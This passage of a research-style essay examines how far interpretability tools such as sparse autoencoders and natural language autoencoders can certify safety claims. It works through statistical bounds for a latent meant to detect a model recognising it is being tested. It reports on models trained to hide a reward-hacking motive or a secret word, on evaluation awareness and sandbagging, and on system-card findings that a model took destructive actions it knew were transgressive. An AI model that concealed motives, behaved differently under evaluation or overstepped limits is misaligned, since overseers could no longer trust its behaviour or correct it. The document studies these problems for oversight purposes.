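The developer's sentence "the model recognised no tests" is a claim of absence, the hardest kind to certify. If L's true firing rate is r, the probability that it never fires in n independent tokens is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on r of about 3/n. So if L never fires in 3 million independent tokens, the certifier can be 95% confident that it fires on at most about one token in a million.

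This bound is on the latent, and the developer's claim is about the concept. If L catches a share s of the cases in which the model recognises a test, the concept's rate can be up to 1/s times as high:

rate of the concept ≤ 3 / (n × s)

| Share of cases that L catches | Upper bound on the concept's rate after 3 million silent tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 2 in a million |
| 25% | 4 in a million |
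| 1% | 100 in a million |
| 0% | No bound |

If no latent tracks the concept, s is zero, and even a trillion tokens without a detection would establish nothing about the concept. So more tokens can't make up for not knowing s.

The certifier usually has to estimate s, which loosens the bound further. Suppose L fires on 25 of 100 known cases. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the certifier can allow 2.5% for each of the two estimates. The upper bound on L's firing rate then rises to 1.23 in a million, and the lower bound on s is 17%, below the observed 25%. The resulting upper bound on the concept's rate is about 7 in a million.

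Tokens from the same transcript aren't independent either. If the 3 million tokens come from 3,000 transcripts, and a model tends to recognise a test throughout a transcript or not at all, the sample size is closer to 3,000. The bound is then one transcript in a thousand if L catches every case, or four in a thousand if it catches a quarter of them. In practice, L will probably fire weakly sometimes, so the certifier has to set a threshold in advance and measure s at that threshold.

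### What could support a claim of absence

**Planted positives** are transcripts in which the certifier knows the concept is present. Mixing them into the sample gives a direct estimate of s. Donnelly and colleagues' model could supply some, because it almost always printed its mark in response to a benchmark's harmful requests when its instructions announced an evaluation. But announced tests are probably easier to detect than tests a model infers from subtle signs. If L catches 90% of the announced tests and 10% of the inferred ones, a bound based on the announced tests will be nine times too low for the inferred ones.

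**Supervised probes** read the activations directly, so they can detect a concept even if the SAE has no latent for it or the latent has a gap. That is how Chanin and colleagues discovered that latent 6510 had missed "short". But a probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn the wrong concept from them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a case in which one concept always appears with a second in the training data. The probe can then rely on the second concept and fail when the first appears without it. For instance, if every labelled case of test recognition is a quiz, the probe may miss test recognition in tasks that use tools. SAEs also failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, so if neither L nor a probe detects a concept, that is weaker evidence of its absence than two independent checks would give.

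**Targeted data** are useful when the concept is rare. If it occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample of 3 million will contain about three cases, and a latent that catches a quarter of all cases will most likely catch one or none of them. Sampling from transcripts that are likely to contain the concept yields more cases for the same effort. Finding enough cases can still be difficult. Anthropic's 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens in all, contained too few relevant passages to test the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent. The results apply only to the kind of text the certifier targeted.

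All three methods require a named concept. A developer who reports that an SAE "found nothing concerning" has not named one, so nobody can plant examples, train a probe or work out how many cases the SAE would have missed.

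## Judging the tool by what it helps people do

A developer who can't prove that an SAE's explanations are true may still be able to prove that people do a task better with the SAE. The certificate would cover a claim about that task, such as "reviewers who consult latent L detect test recognition more often than reviewers who don't". This fits the pragmatist view of explanation. Testing the claim requires correct answers only for the task, which are often much easier to get than a list of the model's features. If the task is to find harmful requests, for example, people can label the requests. The certificate wouldn't cover other tasks or the label on L, since a mislabelled latent can still be a good predictor.

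### A fair comparison

Suppose two groups of reviewers have to decide which transcripts Donnelly and colleagues' model marked as tests, without seeing the marks. One group sees L's activity and the other sees the output of a linear probe. If the developer used 500 marked transcripts to choose L, the probe has to learn from the same 500, and the developer has to put as much work into tuning it. The reviewers' transcripts must be new to both methods. If a tool also changes the model's behaviour, the developer has to measure side effects.

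To put a bound on the result, score each transcript 1 if only the L group judged it correctly, −1 if only the probe group did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is L's advantage in accuracy. The scores have a range of 2, so for 600 independent transcripts and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

2 × √(ln 20 / 1200) ≈ 0.10

A measured advantage of 15 percentage points would therefore certify a true advantage of at least 5.

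Published comparisons often don't meet this standard. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a test of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with directions taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, and steering through an SAE scored 42.3. But the candidate layers differed between the two methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

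In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of SAEs with probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

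Kantamneni and colleagues used a design they call the "quiver of arrows" to keep one lucky SAE classifier from deciding the result. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with only the standard methods available and once with the SAE classifiers added. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner would gain from having the SAE.

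With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to fitting noise. They found no substantial average gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression when the text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French, because it didn't fire on the French words.

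How often SAEs won depended heavily on the baseline. SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the classifiers could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but the standard methods still read only the last token. Once Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAEs' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared after a serious attempt to build a strong baseline.

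### Steering and AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

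3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that is full of the concept but incoherent therefore gets no credit, whereas an ordinary average would give ratings of 2, 2 and 0 a score of 1.33. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. The best methods for detecting a concept included taking the difference between average activations with and without it. SAEs weren't competitive on either task. The supervised methods had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAEs had only the labels already attached to their latents. The concepts tested also came from those labels, so an SAE could lose because a latent that worked well had the wrong label. The result is therefore evidence against SAEs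 combined with their labels, which is what most users would have.

### DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts that used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. They also made harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

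A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse than the probe on the activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

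Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have made them change direction. They were also influenced by the negative results on probing and steering, and by the lack of clear wins elsewhere. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour and turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They were deciding where to focus their research, so their decision doesn't settle whether a particular SAE is good enough for a particular job.

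### Discovery and better choice of latents

One reply is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Probing and steering start from a concept that someone has already named and can give examples of, which is the situation supervised methods are built for. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can support exploration beyond a single prediction task.

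The negative studies contain some evidence that SAEs help people find problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for full stops could separate AI-written from human text, because the AI texts in their dataset more often ended with one. They later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression, so an SAE wasn't necessary, but by then they knew what to look for. A fair test would be to give two teams the same flawed dataset, one with SAEs and one without, and count the problems each finds in a fixed time.

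Another reply is that steering improves when people choose latents well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept only well-matched latents that also affected the output, and tuned the strength separately for each. The SAEs then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but remained behind prompting. The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent, while AxBench's methods had to handle every concept on its list. The new procedure also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they don't need labelled data.

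### Whether readable latents are useful ones

If latents with good labels were also better for steering, a certifier could use label scores as an easier substitute for task tests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, checked this at the level of whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They then compared each SAE's automated label score with its average steering score, measured as in AxBench.

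Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between the two rankings, was 0.30 across all 90 SAEs. It is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 means that the SAE with the better label score in a pair also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed how confident the model was in its next token, and recalculated the steering scores for these latents alone.

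| SAEs compared | τ, all sampled latents | τ, selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| About 50 latents firing per token | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the top two values in the middle column differ reliably from zero. Label scores may therefore help when choosing among very sparse SAEs, but they are a poor guide in general. Noise could explain some of the weakness, since small differences in label scores aren't reliable.

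Wang and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the latents that steer best. The steering score in the last column covers only the selected latents, but the label score covers the whole SAE. Finding out whether well-labelled latents steer better would require comparing individual latents within one SAE.

Their selection method improved steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, average scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The paper reports a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Compared directly with the earlier method's scores, the new scores are 13 to 41% higher. Even the best score is far below 2, and the researchers kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, which may overstate the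 result.

### Blind audits

A blind audit directly tests whether a tool helps people find flaws in a model. One team plants a flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is investigate with or without the tool. The right answer is known because the flaw was planted, and the work resembles what safety teams do.

The best-studied example is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 made by Marks and colleagues. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing answers that recommend doctors. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor who finds these habits must also discover that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward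 models.

SAEs seemed to help at first. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that AI auditors could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but not with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The SAE that worked may have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating documents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game in 2026, an SAE trained only on general text didn't reliably raise the success rate. That SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but the auditors found none for the motive behind them.

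### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a different kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the SAE's list of latents with ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser takes an activation h, which the researchers insert into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs.
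2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training makes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so the researchers start by training both parts on Claude's summaries of the text. The NLA explains 30 to 40% of the variance in activations at that stage, and 60 to 80% by the end of training. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

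### What a good reconstruction verifies

A good reconstruction shows that the text gives the reconstructor enough information to recover much of the activation, but not that each sentence in the text is true. According to The Decoder, claims about the general topic of a passage were right about 64% of the time, and claims about specific quotes or numbers only 24%. People can check these claims against the passage, but nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was thinking.

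In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) traces the problem to the training loss, which compares each reconstruction with a single activation. The text therefore never has to rule out a similar but false description. In a test of one publicly released NLA, the reconstructor scored an activation's own description higher than the description of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It scored the original higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. That result could be chance, since the 95% interval for the 35 cases runs from about 47% to 73%. The originals may also have contained errors, which would make the test harder to pass.

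A natural language autoencoder could also reconstruct well without explaining anything in two other ways. Its two parts could develop a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence against this. The verbaliser could also repeat the words near the activation, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to such methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but it can't account for all of the reconstruction because many of the passages are longer than the descriptions.

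Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful tool. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B and tested them on questions with known answers, such as when a book was written or which method the model used to solve a maths problem. All scores improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, scores on these two tasks fell while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the verbaliser dropped details that auditors want but that don't help reconstruction. A certifier should therefore test the exact version that auditors will use.

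Checking individual claims is more informative than checking reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this in artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, where the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain. For ordinary text, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on checkable claims, but the descriptions became vague when they used the reward throughout training.

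### Natural language autoencoders in the blind audit

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the game with the flawed Haiku model, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models.

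This is good evidence that the tool helps, but several features of the experiment may have made the gain larger than an auditor could expect elsewhere. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. This change probably helped NLA users most.

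The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. It also did not help when auditors could search the text from the first stage of the model's training, because they could find the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". A certificate should therefore state what else the auditors had access to.

An auditor's failure to find a flaw is still weak evidence that the model has none. At a success rate of 13%, an auditor would need 22 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of finding this flaw at least once, and attempts that share a tool, a layer and an AI auditor are unlikely to be independent. The certifier should also run the same audit on a model with no planted motive, to see how often auditors wrongly report one.

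### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The Haiku model had been trained on documents that stated its motive, so the NLA had a phrase to produce. A natural flaw may have no name and no single cause. The auditors also knew there was a flaw to find. On the other hand, Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its motive, and many natural flaws involve no concealment.

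A tool that succeeds on one kind of planted flaw doesn't always succeed on another. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This revealed the secret word in most of the models trained to hide one. On emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, NLAs beat a method that uses only outputs but did worse than the best methods for comparing models. A secret word may be easier to find because it is a single concept.

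The most convincing natural case comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one example, the NLA's text described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data. The guess could have been wrong, so this is stronger evidence than a plausible description. But no second team worked on the problem without an NLA, so we don't know how much time the tool saved or whether ordinary debugging would have found the cause.

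NLAs have also missed what a model stated outright. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers applied the NLA to only 50 tokens from each long answer, but it found no sign of this awareness even at tokens next to the written remark. On evaluation awareness in general, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts only that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, which doesn't establish that the model recognised a test.

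Simple alternatives can still match or beat these tools on natural behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, Qwen3-8B usually judged an author's native language better from the NLA's text than from the author's essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either text, so the tool's value also depends on how capable the auditor is.

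Developers could measure how well the results transfer to natural flaws by using incidents whose causes they have since confirmed, such as the untranslated answers. They would give the old version of the model to auditors who have never heard of the incident, and give half of them the tool. If the true success rates were 13% and 3%, as in the Haiku game, the study would need about 110 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI auditors make that number practical, but the audits would have to cover many incidents, because 110 audits of one flaw would only measure how well the tool finds that flaw.

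## Assembling a certificate for one safety claim

The developer originally claimed, "Latent L shows when the model recognises a test, and the model recognised no tests in this evaluation." L misses some cases, so the absence of a signal from L can't establish that the model recognised no tests. The developer and the certifier therefore agree on a claim about how often the model recognises a test, with a limit of 1%. The evaluation consists of 4,000 questions that the model answers in text and 1,000 tasks that it carries out with tools. A different program generates the prompts for each part, and the developer edits every prompt to remove obvious signs of a test.

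### The certificate file

The certifier completes the entries below and sets the pass marks before seeing any results. A dated copy goes to a third party so that nobody can change the pass marks later. All names and figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model recognised a test in less than 1% of question transcripts and less than 1% of tool transcripts |
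| Model | Model M, release 3, with a checksum of its weights |
| SAE | SAE S, trained on release 3 at layer 20; L is latent 4,117, with a firing threshold of 2.5 |
| Input population | English transcripts from the two prompt generators, after editing |
| Meaning of "recognised" | A copy of M, trained to print a mark when it recognises a test, would print the mark |
| Known cases | Unedited drafts of other prompts from the same generators, on which the copy printed the mark |
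| Assumptions | L responds in M as it does in the copy, and to edited prompts as it does to drafts |
| Exclusions | Other languages; suspicions about the purpose of a request; whether M uses what L reads |
| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, SAE, threshold or prompt generators; new evidence contradicts an assumption; six months pass |

The marked copy follows the method of Donnelly and colleagues. The drafts are needed because edited prompts should rarely trigger the mark, so they alone would provide too few known cases to measure how often L misses one.

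The certifier then runs five checks, each with a 1% chance of error.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L fires on known cases, questions | At least 80% | 456 of 500 | At least 84.4% | Pass |
| L fires on known cases, tools | At least 80% | 4 of 300 | At least 0% | **Fail** |
| L fires in the evaluation, questions | At most 0.2% | 0 of 4,000 | At most 0.12% | Pass |
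| L fires in the evaluation, tools | At most 0.5% | 0 of 1,000 | At most 0.46% | Pass |
| A retrained SAE changes any verdict above | At most 40% | 0 of 10 | At most 37% | Pass |

The bounds on known cases come from Hoeffding's inequality, and the others come from the exact formula for an event that never happened in n trials. The file has no check for false alarms because they could only have prevented the developer from getting an all-clear, and L never fired.

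For questions, L fires on at most 0.115% of transcripts and detects at least 84.4% of cases of recognition. Recognition therefore occurs in at most 0.115% / 0.844, or about 0.14%, of transcripts, well below the 1% limit.

For tools, L did not fire in any of the 1,000 transcripts, but it also failed to fire in nearly all the known cases. Its failure to fire in the evaluation is therefore no evidence about recognition. A failed check can mean that the certifier had too little data. Asiaee's procedure, for example, returns "not certified" whenever the testing budget runs out. Here the failure is clearly due to L, because its firing rate in the known cases would be only about 10% even with the margin of error added.

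The certifier can now issue a narrower claim: "In question transcripts, under the stated assumptions, model M recognised a test at a rate of at most 0.14%. This certificate doesn't cover tasks with tools."

The certifier can legitimately drop the part about tools because the error allowance already covered all five bounds. But a category invented after seeing the results would need new transcripts. Even if L happened to catch all four of its cases in tasks that involve spreadsheets, the certifier could not certify "tasks with spreadsheets" from the same data.

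### Adding up the chances of error

Each bound has at most a 1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. The union bound limits the chance that any of them is wrong:

P(at least one bound is wrong) ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%

The sum can only overstate the risk, since it counts an outcome twice if two bounds fail together. It doesn't require the checks to be independent, which matters because the retrained SAEs reuse the transcripts from the other checks. If the checks were independent, the combined risk would be 4.9%, so assuming independence would barely lower the figure.

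Adding checks also requires fairly few extra transcripts per check. Keeping the total at 5% across 100 checks would limit each check's allowance to 0.05%, but under Hoeffding's inequality each would need only about 65% more transcripts for the same margin.

The allowances don't have to be equal. Retraining an SAE takes far more compute than running another transcript, so the certifier could have given the retraining check 3% and the others 0.5% each. Ten identical verdicts would then have shown the chance of a different verdict to be below 30% instead of 37%, and L's coverage of questions would still have passed, with a bound of 83.9%. The certifier has to choose this split in advance too.

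### What the 5% leaves out

The 5% covers only sampling error. Suppose L actually responds to a fixed answer format, such as "Reply with A, B, C or D". Draft questions often contain this format, and the copy usually prints its mark when the format is present. The developer then edits the format out. L would fire on most of the known cases but never during the evaluation, even if the model recognised a test from other signs. Retrained SAEs would probably contain the same latent.

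In that situation, all five bounds could be correct and the certified claim could still be false. The certifier would have measured how often L responds to recognition in drafts, but the claim is about recognition in edited prompts. More transcripts would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate for drafts more precise.

The certifier can test some assumptions. To test whether L depends on the answer format, they could collect drafts that lack the format but still led the copy to print its mark, and measure how often L fires on them. The assumption that L responds in M as it does in the copy is harder to test, because M prints no mark to compare with.

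If an assumption can't be checked, the file should state it and give the evidence for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which alternative explanations remain unresolved, and whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The claim in this example is predictive. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its assumptions is false should add that to the certificate's 5% chance of error, which leaves about 75% confidence in the certificate instead of the stated 95%.

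### Why a total score would hide the failure

One overall score, which a developer might prefer to a list of verdicts, could hide a failed check. Suppose the checks are scored by the percentage of known cases that L catches, the percentage of evaluation transcripts on which it does not fire, and the percentage of retrained SAEs that give the same result. The example would score 91, 1, 100, 100 and 100, for an average of 78. If the pass mark were 75, the developer would get a certificate that covered tasks with tools, even though L is nearly useless on them.

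The average is high partly because of the failure. A latent that can't detect recognition during tool use also won't fire in the evaluation, where not firing gets a full score. A latent that never fired would score 60.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If catching known cases during tool use counted for 40% of the total and the other checks for 15% each, the score would fall to 59. The developer would then get no certificate, even for the part of the claim about questions, where the evidence is good. Good results on questions can't compensate for missed cases during tool use, so each part of the claim has to pass every check that supports it.

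### When the certificate lapses

Further training ends the certificate, even if the model's behaviour seems unchanged. L has a fixed direction and threshold, but training can move the model's representations. Suppose the model represents a test at strength 3 along L's direction, so L fires because its threshold is 2.5. If training turns that representation by 40°, L's reading drops to 3 × cos 40°, or about 2.3, and L no longer fires. The certifier would have to measure known cases again on the new weights and rerun the evaluation. Training a model against an interpretability tool's readings can also make those readings unreliable.

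The SAE's version matters for the same reason. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained its SAE for Claude Mythos Preview on a snapshot from post-training, the later training stage that shapes a model's behaviour. A certificate for such an SAE would have to identify the snapshot and the model version the readings apply to.

A developer can't transfer the certificate to a similar model either. Two models can behave alike but represent a test along different directions, so similar behaviour doesn't show that L still works. Comparing models can still be reasonable when assessing behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to the company's earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

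New evidence can undermine a certificate even when the model hasn't changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The file for L allows for misses, so one missed case would not undermine its certificate, but a whole type of question on which L never fires would.

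### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

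The code doesn't require interpretability evidence. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, but no method that reads a model's activations. A certificate about test recognition could still be useful to companies that sign the code, because they must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

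If a company relied on an SAE in such an evaluation, the code's general standards would apply. It requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which its glossary defines. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text:

- **Internal validity** means that results are accurate in the setting of the evaluation. A company can support this with large enough samples, separate training and test data, controls for confounding variables, and repeated runs under different conditions.
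- **External validity** means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation. A company can document how the test environment differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Most of the checks in the example would count towards internal validity. The glossary also mentions techniques that increase transparency, but the one it gives as an example is written reasoning that represents a model's "inner workings", not a reading of the model's activations. The code sets no pass mark or maximum error rate for any of this.

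Its rules on expiry are more specific. A company must report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. It must update the report if something seriously weakens that case, such as further post-training, access to new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. The "void if" entry in the example could serve the same purpose for L.

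### Who could issue a certificate

The developer has the easiest access to the model, but it has an interest in the result. The EU code generally requires independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, with expertise in the relevant risk and experience in evaluating models. The developer has to give them adequate access, which can include activations and gradients. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but training a marked copy and ten new SAEs could easily take longer.

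An outside evaluator could therefore produce a file like the one above as part of a wider model evaluation. But a company may go without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, which could happen with a method that few outsiders have used on a frontier model. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Standards bodies don't fill the gap. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists being explainable and interpretable among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it doesn't set an error rate for the tools that provide the explanations. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified under it, but the certificate covers the company's management system and doesn't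 establish that L detects anything.

None of these documents creates a scheme for certifying interpretability tools. There is no accredited certifier, no agreed set of checks and no official pass mark. Anyone who issued a certificate for L today would do so on their own authority, and its value would depend on whether others could inspect and repeat the work.

### How system cards use interpretability

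System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are the main place where interpretability evidence now supports safety claims. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Later cards have used these tools for several purposes, which need different amounts of certification.

The least demanding purpose for an interpretability tool is choosing which transcripts to read. According to the outside summary *Section 4b*, an automated system for Claude Mythos Preview identified SAE latents for concepts such as deception and evaluation awareness, and regularly sampled transcripts from post-training. If a latent fires on a transcript for a harmless reason, a reviewer loses a few minutes. The method can be useful even with a high miss rate, as long as nobody assumes a transcript is safe because no latent fired.

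Other statements describe what a model represents. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The claim about awareness goes beyond what the behaviour shows, and it matters for deciding how to correct the model. A certificate for this claim would need to give a false-alarm rate, measured on similar actions that break no rule, and show that the readings don't merely reflect words such as "delete" or "override".

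Developers can use interventions to study test recognition without having to treat an inactive latent as evidence that the model didn't recognise a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who runs this experiment doesn't have to show that the model recognised no tests, because the experiment estimates how much recognition changes the model's behaviour. It can still underestimate the effect if the inhibition misses some of those representations.

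Outside reviewers have questioned how much confidence the cards justify. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card's thoroughness but argues that it underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, but it doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. It doesn't evaluate the models directly. A published certificate file would give such reviewers more to check, especially if it included the pass marks and the failed results.

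### Where the certificate would fit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this definition from older safety-critical industries and stresses that developers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as one type of evidence alongside others such as tests and data from real use. An SAE certificate would therefore support one step in a larger argument.

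For model M, that step might be, "The model's good behaviour in the evaluation was not due to recognising a test." The certificate supports this step for questions the model answers in text. If the company plans to release M as an agent that uses tools, the certificate does not cover the part of the evaluation most relevant to that use. The company would need other evidence for that part, such as an intervention on test recognition or a probe that detects the cases L misses.

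A safety case can also state which of its simplifications are false. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that a model represents each feature along a single direction is a good candidate. The certificate on L only requires this assumption to be accurate enough for one latent to catch 80% of known cases, and the certifier can measure whether it does. A claim to have found all of a model's features would depend on the assumption much more.

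Barrett and colleagues also warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose that the decision-maker should be able to explain the argument, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it, and should record what they don't understand. For the certificate on L, a simple test would be to ask the decision-maker what it shows when L does not fire during tool use. The correct answer is "nothing", and someone who had seen only an overall score of 78 would probably get it wrong. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.

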